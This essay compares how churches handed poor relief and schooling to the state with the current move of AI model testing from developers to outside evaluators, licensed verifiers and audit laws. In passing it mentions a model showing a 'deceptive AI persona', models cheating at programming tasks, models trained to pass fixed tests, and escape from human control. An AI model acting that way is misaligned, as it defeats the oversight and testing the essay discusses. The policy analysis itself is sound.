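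Hungerman's point about motives applies here too. A developer that tests only because it wants somebody to catch dangerous models has less reason to continue once another body does the job well. A developer that tests to satisfy a law, or to convince a bank that its product is reliable, would carry on. The developer motivated only by safety could therefore cut more, though it might also care enough to want two sets of tests.

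### Testing during training

Training a large model takes weeks or months, and developers test saved checkpoints for faults throughout. If the model has learned to cheat at programming tasks, for example, they try to trace the cheating to particular training data or a badly designed reward. They correct the cause, go back to an earlier checkpoint if necessary, and continue training. They need the test results quickly, and someone who understands the results has to be able to change or stop the training.

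Anthropic had seen what METR's review calls a "deceptive AI persona" in early snapshots of a model, and METR asked how the company had dealt with it and whether that had worked. An evaluator who received only the finished model might never have known about the persona, and would have had no chance to fix it.

An outside body could take over this testing only by joining the team that trains the model. It would then be auditing a model it had helped to make, and would lose much of the independence that made it useful. It could instead watch the tests, repeat some of them and ask to see the results, as METR plans to do with a large training run at OpenAI. The developer would still need its own people to run the tests and act on the results.

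This makes a developer's testing unlikely to fall below a certain minimum, but that minimum may leave out the tests that matter most to the public. Hungerman's study of disability benefits and the New Deal study both found weak signs that churches spent more on their own running costs while cutting charity. A developer might similarly keep the tests it needs to make its product work and drop the ones that mainly protect outsiders.

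If outside testing crowds out developers' own, it will probably start with tests of whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Outside specialists can run many of these tests on a nearly finished model, and they do much less for sales than tests for deception. Developers have some commercial reason to keep testing for deception, because customers do not want an agent that lies about having finished a job.

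### The departures of 2026

Several people left developers' safety teams in 2026, which may at first suggest that developers are losing capacity as outside evaluators grow. In July, OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left as the company merged safety and research under one vice president (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, in the same month, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

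A merger like this could mean that fewer people check models, or that the same people work more closely with those who train them. An outsider cannot tell which without staff numbers.

David Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned by early October after three and a half years at the company. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports Robinson's complaint that the rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. Robinson wanted the rigour of a nuclear plant and blamed OpenAI's culture rather than a missing rule. Robinson called that culture "broken" in an interview with NPR's Scott Simon (*Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

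The most widely discussed resignation was that of Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic on 8 September. Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, rather than on a safety team. Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI, a previous employer, of "gambling with our lives" and said they should not be making such decisions alone. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure it is under, but not fake.

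Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Hubinger has stayed at Anthropic, and thinks the company is trying its best but has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

None of these people said they were leaving because outside evaluators had made their work unnecessary. Robinson objected to the pace of launches and Coxon to the race between companies. OpenAI's July changes came before Sam Altman promised in September to give evaluators employee-like access, and well before the November pilots. In October, OpenAI dismissed three more safety researchers after a dispute over handling sensitive information. These are losses of capacity, but there is no good evidence that crowd-out caused them.

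A closer case is Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August to join METR. The reasons given in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) are that competition pushes every developer to underinvest in safety, and that the public will not demand restraint while it cannot see what is happening inside the companies. Benton wants to show that independent checks are possible.

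Here the growth of an outside body reduced a developer's staff because METR gave Benton somewhere else to do the work, not because Anthropic decided to do less. The total number of people doing it stayed the same, and would rise if Anthropic hired a replacement. Many moves like this could still weaken developers' teams, especially if the most experienced people leave.

On 8 October, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio (2026) called on insiders to move to outside groups such as LawZero, a nonprofit Bengio founded to build AI that is safe by design. Bengio accepts that insiders have far more information and resources than the public, but argues that safety work inside the companies is not slowing a dangerous race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. Canada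 and Germany have committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work.

Whether this is good advice depends partly on whether outside work can replace internal work. If it can, a tester who moves from a developer to an evaluator can do much the same job with more independence. But if evaluators need people inside developers to produce the evidence they check and tell them where to look, they lose that help when those people leave. Benton also describes a common worry among staff that less conscientious people would replace them. Someone who moves to LawZero will be building AI, so a developer would lose a tester and no evaluator would gain one.

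### What would settle the question

There were six public departures among safety staff between July and October: Heidecke, Robinson, Benton and the three people OpenAI dismissed. Six people would be 3 per cent of a safety staff of 200, which is not unusual turnover for a few months, but 15 per cent of a staff of 40. Five of the six worked at OpenAI, however, and some were senior enough that a headcount understates the loss. Developers do not regularly publish how many people work on safety or how many they have hired, so we cannot tell from the departures alone whether a team is shrinking.

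Every quarter, developers could publish how many staff and how much computing they devote to safety, broken down by type of work. The figures should separate tests during training, tests for catastrophic risks and time spent on audits, because a rise in audit work could hide a fall in testing. METR has already examined data on total headcount at Anthropic, so embedded evaluators could reasonably ask for this breakdown.

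Even good figures could hide displacement, because developers are growing. Suppose Larkfield has 20 people testing for biological risks and 20 testing for hacking. Outsiders begin to test for biological risks only. A year later Larkfield has 22 people on biology and 30 on hacking. Neither team has shrunk, but if the biology team would otherwise have grown as fast as the hacking team, outside testing has kept it eight people smaller.

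The comparison fails if hacking became more urgent that year. The Depression posed the same problem for the New Deal study. A serious accident might lead a developer to hire more safety staff and invite outsiders at the same time, which would hide crowd-out. It might also drive staff to resign just as the outsiders arrive, which would look like crowd-out even though it wasn't.

Researchers therefore need cases where outside evaluation increases for reasons unrelated to the developer's own situation. Illinois will require large developers to have yearly audits from 2028, so researchers could compare those developers' safety teams with the teams at companies just below the revenue threshold. But there may be only a handful of companies on either side of the threshold, and they differ in many other ways.

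A regulator could do better by randomizing, as the researchers in Gujarat did with pollution auditors. Each year it could choose at random which risks outsiders would test at each developer, then track the developer's own work on those risks. Outside testing would be a substitute for internal testing if the developer did less of its own, and a complement if it did more. The regulator could also see whether a developer rebuilt its team after the outsiders moved on to another risk.

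Transluce's and Apollo's pilots at OpenAI are too short to show whether outside testing replaces a developer's own, because a company could hardly change its hiring plans before the pilots end. System cards could provide a rougher measure in the meantime. If Larkfield's last three cards reported 12, nine and five biological tests of its own, while tests by outsiders rose from two to ten, that would suggest substitution, though five good tests can be worth more than 12 poor ones.

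## Dividing the work between public, private and original providers

Transfers from church to state seldom moved a whole service. Churches often kept part of the work for generations, sometimes at public expense, and since 1996 American governments have invited them back into some of it. Most plans for AI evaluation would also divide the work among public agencies, private bodies and developers.

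### How countries divided their schools

Ansell and Lindvall studied primary schooling in 19 countries between 1870 and 1939, then repeated the analysis with eight more from Latin America and southern and central Europe. They classified each national system by whether it was centralized, whether it was secular, and whether it subsidized private schools. A system counted as centralized if the state employed the teachers, or if local and regional authorities had little say over teachers' jobs and pay. They focused on teachers because they thought teachers' loyalties strongly influenced who controlled a school. A system counted as secular only if no church helped to run the public schools, so mixed systems counted as religious. It counted as subsidized if private schools received any public money.

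By the end of the period, 13 of the 19 countries had secular public schools and did not fund private schools. Canada, Denmark and the Netherlands had secular public schools but also funded private ones. In Belgium, municipalities could adopt Catholic schools as their public schools. Ireland and the United Kingdom had church-run public schools and also subsidized private ones.

These totals don't show how long the change took. If we count each country once for every year it is in the study, churches helped to run public schools, or private schools received public money, in about 42 per cent of cases. Even the 13 countries had not taken over all schooling, because private religious schools survived in all of them.

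Richer and more urban countries were no more likely to centralize their schools, but politics made a large difference. In the study's model, the chance of a centralized system is 59 per cent for a democracy under liberal or social democratic governments, 56 per cent for a right-wing authoritarian state, and 10 per cent for a democracy under conservatives. Liberals and social democrats wanted to weaken local elites, while fascists wanted to teach a new national identity. People with very different aims could also support a national agency for AI evaluation, so its creation would be a poor guide to how a later government might use it.

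### Why established churches kept their schools

An established church is a country's official church, such as the Church of England. In countries without one, the model's estimated chance of secular public schools is 83 per cent if liberals and social democrats never governed during the decade, and almost 100 per cent if they governed throughout. In countries with one, the chance is 1 per cent if they never governed and 46 per cent if they governed throughout.

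The parishes' existing organisation partly explains this. An established church was also part of the state, so a government could leave schools to it without handing power to a rival. In Catholic countries without a state church, such as France, a national school system directly challenged the church, and the state often settled the conflict by taking over the schools. In countries with several strong denominations, none wanted another to run schools that everybody's children attended.

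Established churches could keep a role in public schools for a long time even under unfriendly governments. Liberals and social democrats dominated Danish politics from the 1900s and Swedish politics from the 1910s, but neither country fully secularized its public schools until the 1930s. Swedish parish priests had permanent seats on school councils until 1930.

Belgium shows the danger of moving faster. A liberal government took over primary education in 1879 and shut the Catholic Church out of public schools. Within months, 30 per cent of pupils and 20 per cent of teachers had left for private Catholic schools. The Catholics won the 1884 election and soon undid the reform.

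The percentages for established churches rest on few independent cases. Only six of the 19 countries had an established church at any point, and school systems changed so rarely that two decades in the same country are hardly separate observations. Finland is also an exception to the pattern, because it had secular public schools throughout even though its church was established until 1918. The pattern still held when the study added the eight other countries.

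As a rough parallel, a government that treats AI developers as partners in defence or industrial policy may see little reason to take testing away from them. But a state church was part of the government's own administration, and a developer is not, so a government that leaves testing to developers has much less control over how they do it.

### Why some governments paid for church schools

Subsidies for private schools were most common where Catholics were numerous but not dominant. The modelled chance of a subsidy was 8 per cent in a country with no Catholics, 44 per cent where Catholics were a quarter of the population, 61 per cent where they were half, and 8 per cent again where everyone was Catholic.

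A religious minority could win a subsidy only if it distrusted the public schools and was large enough to make politicians care. An overwhelming majority had little need for one because there was no serious conflict between denominations.

The Netherlands is the standard example. Its constitution of 1848 let Catholics and Protestants open their own schools, but without public money. In 1878 a liberal government raised school standards, and many religious schools closed because they could not afford to meet them. An antiliberal coalition won power in the next decade, and an act of 1889 covered about a third of private schools' costs. In 1917 a constitutional amendment gave all primary schools equal funding.

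England's compromise was the Education Act of 1870, which created local boards to open schools where there were too few, but first gave the churches a grace period to found more of their own with public support. The Church of England founded so many in that period that it ran the only school in many rural areas.

The Dutch closures of 1878 are a warning for anyone who wants to license AI evaluators. Demanding standards without funding could force smaller evaluators to close and leave the work to those with the richest backers. The settlement of 1917 is harder to copy. Under a similar arrangement, people who distrust METR's ties to effective altruism, or who distrust a government agency, could each get public money for an evaluator they prefer. But Dutch parents who disagreed could send their children to different schools, whereas a developer either releases a model or doesn't. If two publicly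 funded evaluators disagree about whether a model is safe, somebody still has to decide which one to follow.

### Churches return as contractors

Charitable Choice, a provision of the 1996 American welfare law, required states to consider religious organisations whenever they hired nonprofits to deliver social services (Bentzen and Sperling, *God Politics*, 2023). It also let churches provide these services in religious surroundings, where earlier rules had required a neutral setting. In 2001 President George W. Bush opened a White House office to promote partnerships with religious groups, and many states appointed officials to work with these groups.

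This only partly reversed the earlier transfer. Churches could compete for more of the work, but governments still chose and paid for the services.

States adopted these faith-based initiatives at different times between 1996 and 2009, which let Bentzen and Sperling estimate the initiatives' effects. They compared changes in survey answers in states that had adopted measures with changes in states that had not yet done so. Their main survey covered 52,000 people. They found no systematic differences between the two groups of states beforehand, and the results held when they compared only neighbouring counties across state borders.

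The initiatives increased religious participation by nearly two percentage points and led to more religious nonprofits. Beliefs changed mainly among conservative Protestants, the group behind the policy. But the study found no general improvement in eighteen measures of well-being, including income, health and employment. Earlier research it cites found that congregations did not provide more social services or receive more government funding.

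Congregations are only one kind of religious provider, so separate religious charities may have done more. Still, the policy clearly produced more organisations, but there is little sign that it produced more help for the poor. A government that opens AI evaluation to private bodies could make the same mistake if it judged success by the number of licences it issued. It would do better to count the tests those bodies completed and the faults that developers fixed as a result.

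### Four ways to divide AI evaluation

A government could test the models itself. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would require developers above a computing threshold to submit their models to a Department of Energy programme for testing before putting them on the market. Unlike Britain's AI Security Institute, the programme would not depend on developers' goodwill. But it would have to compete with developers for staff, and a backlog could delay every major release.

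A public agency could instead supervise private auditors. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of American radio equipment. Private firms collect and judge the evidence that a device meets the rules, and public bodies check the firms. There are far too many devices for officials to inspect each one, and the tests are standard enough for private firms to run.

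A government could also leave the testing with developers and inspect them, much as the EU's AI Act does. This keeps the work with the people who know the model best and can test it during training. But an inspector who starts from the developer's results may never learn about a danger the developer did not test for.

The fourth option is the independent verification organization, or IVO. Unlike an ordinary private auditor, an IVO checks for an outcome that the government sets, and the government can revoke its licence.

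### How a licensed verifier would work

The IVO model grew out of academic work on "regulatory markets" by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. According to AI Frontiers, the policy writer Dean Ball developed a related version, and the nonprofit Fathom turned that into model legislation. The most detailed bill so far is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Suppose it became law and Larkfield, the invented developer, were large enough for its strictest rules to apply:

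1. Congress sets the outcome. Larkfield must reduce catastrophic risks far enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh them. A risk is catastrophic if the model could materially contribute, in one incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve help with a weapon, a serious crime or cyberattack by the model without meaningful human oversight, or its escape from human control.
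2. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, licenses the IVOs. Each applicant submits a plan that covers its methods, its staff and how it will keep up with the technology. It must also show that it is independent of the AI industry.
3. Larkfield hires an IVO. This duty applies to developers that, over the previous three years, had revenues above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on developing AI.
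4. The IVO assesses whether Larkfield's safety framework, governance, monitoring and precautions are adequate, including for models that only Larkfield's staff use. Larkfield must give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems.
5. At least every six months, the IVO reports to Larkfield and the Under Secretary at the same time. It lists any weaknesses, the remedies it recommends and any limits on its access.
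6. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, provisionally for up to 45 days or by a final order for 90 days at a time.

The bill gives IVOs an unusual reason to report bad news. An IVO loses its licence if models it has verified turn out not to meet the standard, unless it identified the problem, recommended an adequate remedy, and can show that the developer failed to carry it out. A lenient IVO therefore risks its whole business. How well this works depends on whether failures are discovered, since an IVO that overlooks a weakness may keep its licence for years if the weakness never causes an accident.

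How much testing an IVO would do is less clear. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes an earlier draft as calling for an "independent crash-test of the product", with IVOs examining the models themselves. The bill defines an assessment as a review of the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and precautions, and the definition does not mention model testing. An applicant could include its own model tests in its plan, and the Under Secretary could require them. If neither happens, some IVOs might mostly review the developer's results.

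The duty to hire an IVO would also take effect only a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with room for a client, so it would never begin if no qualified body applied. A separate duty to commission a yearly compliance audit, much like the one in Illinois, would start a year after the law passed and would also cover somewhat smaller developers.

### What developers gain, and where the bills stand

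Verification is voluntary under the state proposals, so they have to offer developers something in return. The federal bill would make it compulsory for the largest companies, but would spare them separate state rules by overriding laws such as those in California, New York and Illinois.

| Measure | Who sets the standard | Who licenses the verifiers | What the developer gains | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
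| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Congress, with detailed rules from the Under Secretary | The Under Secretary | One national set of rules | Introduced 23 July 2026; not yet on the House floor in mid-September |
| California SB 813 | A private body accredited by the state | The state attorney general | A shield from lawsuits over harm | Failed in the 2025–26 session |
| Connecticut pilot | The state | The consumer-protection department, for up to five IVOs | Help in court, without full protection, and a mark of trust for customers | Enacted in May 2026 |
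| Virginia study | Not decided | Not decided | Not decided | Legislature ordered a study in April 2026 |

The FRONTIER Act has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and the House referred it to two committees on the day they introduced it (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the floor. If Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act before the current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

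Developers broadly support independent checks but disagree about what should follow from a bad result. Fathom compared the proposals that Anthropic and OpenAI published around June 2026. Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block a model if outside assessors found its risks unacceptable, and suggested pooled funding and safeguards to stop developers from seeking out lenient evaluators. OpenAI would have let developers hire their own auditors and given the government only an advisory role. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI later endorsed the FRONTIER Act's audits. The bill goes further than OpenAI's earlier proposal by letting the Commerce Secretary suspend a model.

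### A method for choosing who does what

Stein and colleagues studied nine audit systems to look for a general rule. Eight are American and cover company accounts, securities ratings, radio devices, aircraft, medical software, and cybersecurity for nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth is the EU's system for large online platforms.

One study splits an audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it, since different bodies can do each part. It then scores each industry on factors such as the possible harm to outsiders, how well people understand the risks, the cost of checking a company's claims, the sensitivity of the information, and how much a few firms dominate the market. Public bodies did more of the work where these scores were high, as with aircraft and nuclear cybersecurity, than they did for radio devices and company accounts.

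They derive three steps from this. The first is to ask how critical the audit is, based on the possible harm, the uncertainty about it, the cost of checking and the sensitivity of the information. A highly critical audit needs a public body or an auditor that the government appoints. The second is to ask who has, or could build, the staff, skills and access to do the work efficiently. This matters most for less critical audits, especially when there are many to do. The third is to choose the type of auditor whose strengths fit the job.

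The study describes who audits in each industry but does not measure how well they do it, so a common arrangement could still be a bad one. It also covers only nine industries, and some of its measures are crude. For instance, it measures public concern by counting Google News results.

The scores also leave open how critical AI is. On a scale from 1 to 3, Stein and colleagues put advanced AI between 1.7 and 2.86, depending on how its risks and its market develop. For comparison, securities ratings average 1.5 and nuclear cybersecurity 2.66. Two people could use the method and reach opposite conclusions if one thinks AI is about as dangerous as a bad credit rating and the other thinks it is worse than a hacked reactor.

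### How many people a public body would need

Stein and colleagues estimated staffing by dividing each industry's public auditing staff by its revenue, then multiplying by $25 billion, their figure for the American generative AI industry's revenue in 2024. Aviation, for example, had about 29 staff per billion dollars, which gives roughly 720 for AI.

| Field | Public auditing staff | Scaled to the AI industry of 2024 |
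|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | Under 30 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Securities ratings | 30 | Under 30 |
| Radio devices | Under 30 | Under 30 |
| Company accounts | Under 30 | Under 30 |

They conclude that a public body in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU would need hundreds of auditing staff if AI's risks stay high and a few companies dominate the market. They call this a rough first estimate, and it is very rough because the nuclear figure relies on about 40 people and a market of only half a billion dollars. A small error in the size of that market would change the answer by hundreds of staff. Revenue is also a poor guide to the amount of testing needed, since a developer can double its sales of a model without the model having to be tested again.

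The bottom row understates the staff needed to supervise private auditors. It includes a couple of officials at the Securities and Exchange Commission but leaves out the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the nonprofit that Congress set up to inspect audit firms, which has employed hundreds of people. A government that leaves AI audits to private firms would need a similar body to check their work properly.

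### Two audits at Larkfield

Suppose a government wants to know whether Larkfield's new model could help somebody make a biological weapon. The possible harm is enormous, and experts disagree about how likely it is. In a proper test, specialists work with the model over a long period to see what they can get out of it, which is expensive. The results could also serve as instructions for a terrorist. These factors make the test highly critical, so under Stein and colleagues' method it should go to a public body or government-appointed experts. There are few developers, so the number of tests should be manageable, and a public body can arrange security clearances. Larkfield would still help by providing the model and its records.

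A simpler test might consist of a thousand multiple-choice questions about biology. Under the method, a private body could usually run this kind of test, because it is standard and needs no inside access. But if the questions contain dangerous information, the test may also belong with the public body.

Now suppose the government wants to know how Larkfield is governed. The auditor would check who can stop a release, whether staff record incidents, and whether managers follow the company's own risk procedures. Auditors in other industries have done similar work for years, mostly by reading documents and interviewing people, and much of what they learn would not endanger the public if it leaked. Under the method, private auditors would therefore do this work, and a public body would accredit them and penalize poor work.

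The staffing estimates also differ sharply. Stein and colleagues expect expert testing for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers to take 10 to 100 people a month for each model if the risks prove serious. Their estimates for collecting and judging evidence on governance, including project management, total five to 38 weeks of one person's time.

The line between testing models and auditing governance is less clear than it was in 2024. METR's assessment of Anthropic used interviews and internal records, much as a governance audit would, yet Anthropic redacted it heavily. The two audits at Larkfield also depend on each other. If the public testers find the model dangerous, the governance auditor has to check what Larkfield's managers did about it, and may need to see the sensitive results to do so. A government could give a few private auditors security clearances or have public staff do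 that part of the audit.

### Arguments over private verifiers

Supporters of IVOs think private bodies can keep up with AI better than a government can. In a statement on the FRONTIER Act, Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argued that nobody can write perfect rules for a technology that changes faster than the law, and that competing verifiers would keep improving their methods. Private bodies can also pay more than the civil service and hire faster, and they should be less affected by elections than the American government's evaluation center.

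The case for competition is weaker than the case for private staff. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the bill, said in a statement released by Rep. Obernolte's office that it focuses on only "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models. Suppose there are five such companies. If five IVOs share them equally, each has a single client and could not survive losing it. If one IVO serves all five, it can survive losing a client, but it has no competitors to make it improve. Fathom itself accepts that a competitive market suits voluntary verification better than compulsory checks for catastrophic risk.

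Having the developer choose and pay its verifier adds to this pressure, and critics have proposed compulsory insurance as an alternative. The FRONTIER Act addresses the problem through rules on conflicts of interest and funding, and a yearly report to Congress on whether IVOs remain independent. Its licensing rules could also help, but only if the Under Secretary's office has enough experts to recognise a poor assessment. Private verifiers would reduce the number of specialists the government needs, but it would still need some.

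Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step forward but warns that oversight will begin too late without truly independent verification and records made as events happen. An IVO that starts work after training cannot easily reconstruct tests that nobody recorded. Requiring developers to log their tests as they run them would help both public and private evaluators.

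The most serious objection is that the standard requires an IVO to make a value judgment for the people who would bear a model's risks, though they did not choose the IVO and cannot vote it out. The IVO has to judge whether Larkfield's precautions are good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks. Even with technical evidence that the model makes an attack somewhat more likely, the IVO still has to decide how much extra risk of mass death is worth accepting in return for better medicines or cheaper software.

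The Under Secretary could set a more precise standard in the detailed rules, which would leave IVOs with less to decide. Congress could also split the job, as Stein and colleagues' three stages allow. The IVO would collect the evidence and estimate the risk, and a public official would decide whether the risk was acceptable. Decisions might take longer and would be more exposed to politics, but voters would know who was responsible for them.

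## Where the precedent holds and where it breaks down

English local authorities ran compulsory poor relief from 1601 until the welfare state replaced it in 1948. In that sense the service survived its move from church to state. But Parliament and local officials repeatedly changed who could get relief, in what form and on what conditions. AI evaluation might change as much if it became a routine legal requirement.

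### How poor relief changed after 1601

The distinction between the deserving and undeserving poor predates state poor relief. In *Civility, honesty and the identification of the deserving poor in seventeenth-century England*, Hindle traces it back to St Paul, who wrote that anyone who would not work should not eat. The Elizabethan poor laws made this moral distinction official, and overseers had to apply it to their own neighbours at the ratepayers' expense.

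Healey's *Social Discipline and the Refusal of Poor Relief* (2024) studied how officials did this in Lancashire. The county's archives hold more than 5,000 petitions in which poor people asked magistrates for relief, and 182 cases from 1646 to 1730 in which a township, a northern subdivision of a parish, asked magistrates to cut or stop someone's relief. In 109 of these cases the township argued that the pauper or a close relative could work. In 72 it cited property or relatives who could help. Only 32 cases involved complaints about bad behaviour, such as drinking or insolence, and in these the township almost always added that the person could manage without relief.

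Officials had to watch paupers closely to make these arguments. One township argued that Alice Hey must be fit for work because people had seen her 14 miles from Preston at eight in the morning and in the town by early afternoon. Another objected that a woman on relief had taken her 14-year-old son out of work and sent him to school. Magistrates sided with the township in 108 of the 148 cases whose outcome Healey could trace. The petitions are a poor guide to how overseers treated most paupers, because these disputes were unusually bitter and the petitions give only the officials' side. They are better evidence of which arguments officials expected to win.

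The *Poor Relief Act 1662* allowed the removal of newcomers who might need relief and lived in homes worth less than £10 a year. They were sent back to the last parish where they had legally settled, unless they gave security against the cost. This gave overseers a reason to ask whether a hungry family was their responsibility before asking how much help it needed. A family that wanted to move could get a certificate in which its home parish accepted responsibility for it. In 1762 a Lancashire husbandman named James Carr needed one to move six or seven miles.

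Carr's certificate was a printed form, number 18 in the catalogue of the London stationer John Coles. *The Settlement of the Poor and the Rise of the Form* (Tadmor, 2017) describes how settlement law created a large trade in such forms. Officials began to use them for matters they had previously settled by negotiation or not dealt with at all. Parliament had not planned this. Tadmor's book *The Settlement of the Poor in England* notes that legislators finalised important provisions in a few days at most, and that the effects lasted for centuries.

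*Knatchbull's Act / Workhouse Test Act*, passed in 1723, allowed a parish to open a workhouse, or pay a contractor to run one, and refuse other help. Anyone who refused to enter lost their place on the relief register and any entitlement to relief. Officials called this a test because they assumed only desperate people would accept the workhouse. It saved them from investigating each case, but it measured willingness to enter a workhouse rather than need. A destitute widow who would rather go hungry than leave her home would fail it. *The 1723 Poor Relief Act* counts about 2,000 parish workhouses by the mid-1770s, although most parishes ran none. Boyer finds that the vast majority of paupers still received relief at home.

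Relief also became more generous at times. In 1795, when food was expensive, Berkshire magistrates meeting at Speenhamland guaranteed each household a minimum weekly income based on the price of bread and family size. Magistrates and overseers in much of southern England used similar scales in years of high prices.

The reform of 1834 went the other way. Its royal commission argued, in a passage reproduced in The Peel Web's *Principles of a sound system of Poor Relief*, that a pauper must be worse off than the poorest independent labourer, or labourers would prefer relief to work. The commission also complained that those who gave out relief knew very little about how these labourers lived, so it was setting a standard that nobody had properly measured. Boyer reports that real spending per head fell by 43 per cent between 1831 and 1841, but historians disagree about how far the new rules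 ended relief at home for people who could work.

In the 1870s relief shrank again, this time without new regulations. Central officials and a charity campaign persuaded local boards to stop relief for many people living in their own homes, and the number receiving it at home fell by a third in five years. A service can evidently change a lot even if the law requiring it does not.

### If evaluation became a compliance task

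Brundage and colleagues worry that AI auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". The history of the workhouse test suggests one way this could happen. A legislature might require every large developer to pass five named tests. These tests would be easy to run and to defend in court, but they are only a proxy for whether a model is dangerous. Larkfield, the invented developer, could train its models on similar questions until they passed. An evaluator who noticed a new danger would have no duty, and perhaps no budget, to investigate it.

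Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures instead of just confirming the company's. They also want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, so that the finding lapses automatically when those conditions change. Both ideas would help, but they give the auditor more discretion, and a developer that fails a test its competitor never had to take will call that unfair.

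Evaluation could also become narrower, because officials who enforce a threshold spend much of their time deciding who falls above or below it. In 1723 Parliament stopped people from gaining a permanent settlement by buying property for less than £30, presumably because some had been doing so. An evaluator bound by a computing threshold like California's might never look at a model just below it, however capable the model was. Evaluation could also leave out dangers that are hard to define in a statute, such as a model's tendency to deceive its developer.

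The people training a model might have to wait longer for results. A tester at Larkfield who sees a model cheating can now tell the training team the same day. If the result could become evidence in a legal case, Larkfield's lawyers may want to read it first. The 1723 act slowed poor relief in a similar way. A magistrate could order relief only after the parish refused it, the applicant swore to a good reason for it, and the overseers had a chance to object. These steps made fraud harder but also delayed relief for honest applicants.

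In an emergency, the act let overseers pay people who were not on the register. An evaluation law could include a similar exception, letting testers report an urgent finding to the training team at once and finish the paperwork later.

Legal routine also had benefits, since it gave every parish the same duty and the same kinds of officer. Even so, London Lives' *Parish Relief* describes wide differences in generosity between London parishes. A common set of AI tests would at least let people compare developers' scores, which is difficult when each developer designs its own tests.

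The law also required each parish to keep a book naming everyone on relief, with the date they first received it and the reason. From 1723, an officer who charged the parish for regular payments to someone not in the book risked a £5 fine. A register of AI evaluations could list every model tested, the tests used and the reasons for any exemption. Even if it left out sensitive results, it would show which models nobody had examined.

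Some public labels did harm as well as good. Hindle describes how a statute of 1697 made people on relief, including old people whom everyone considered deserving, wear a badge with their parish's initials. But London Lives' *The Poor Law and Charity* points out that the badge also showed passers-by that the parish had vetted the wearer, so they could give alms with more confidence. A certificate for an AI model would similarly reassure customers, who would probably not investigate further, so the certificate would need to state clearly what the evaluator had not tested.

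The poor may also have gained a right to relief. Hindle thinks they had only a right to apply for it, but the legal historian Charlesworth argues that destitute people had a legal right to relief itself, and cites an 1803 judgment that confirmed it even for people without a settlement. Healey finds that most of the Lancashire paupers who appealed to the magistrates seem to have won a pension. People who relied on monastery leftovers had nothing comparable. A law on AI could similarly let a hospital or a city government demand an evaluation of a model it depends on, and appeal if the evaluator refused. This might be the greatest benefit, since most outside evaluation now happens only if a developer agrees to it.

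### Five differences between churches and developers

A developer creates the risks it tests for, whereas the Church did not create most of the poverty it relieved. Monks collected rents and tithes from poor people, but population growth and rising prices did far more to impoverish them. This difference weakens the case for paying the old provider to keep doing the work, as many governments did with church schools. A subsidy to a parish school paid for other people's children to learn, whereas a subsidy for Larkfield's testing would cover part of the cost of making its own product safe. A levy on developers therefore seems fairer.

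Governments can also keep a model off the market if they cannot test it well enough. Tudor ministers had no similar option, because Parliament could not prevent bad harvests.

Overseers could find the poor by walking around the parish, but outside evaluators cannot examine a model in depth unless its developer cooperates or the law forces it to. Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can run and study them, but the training records usually stay private. This dependence on developers weakens the warning that an old provider can disappear decades before its replacement is ready. No government could sensibly close developers' testing teams and start again elsewhere while the developers went on building models. A more likely failure is an external body that has staff, money and a legal mandate but too little access to models and training records to do its job.

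Charity was part of the Church's mission and did not delay any sales, but a bad test result can delay an AI developer's release. If Larkfield expects a new model to add $1 billion a year to its revenue, a four-week delay would cost it about $77 million, and more if customers go to a competitor. California's maximum fine is only $1 million, so the fine alone would not give Larkfield enough reason to wait.

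For the same reason, the American clergy's welcome for the New Deal is a poor guide to how developers will behave. Developers may also cut their own testing by more than churches are estimated to have cut charity as public spending rose, because less testing can save time as well as money. The contrast is not absolute, since the monks spent only a small share of their income on alms, and some people who work for developers regard safety as their main purpose.

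England's transfer took generations, while AI models change within months. An overseer in 1660 could still follow the act of 1601 because widows and orphans needed much the same help. Brundage and colleagues warn that an AI audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. Illinois's audit duty starts a year and a half after the law's passage. A developer that releases a major model every three months would release six in that time, and METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has sped up suggests that each could be a bigger step than the last.

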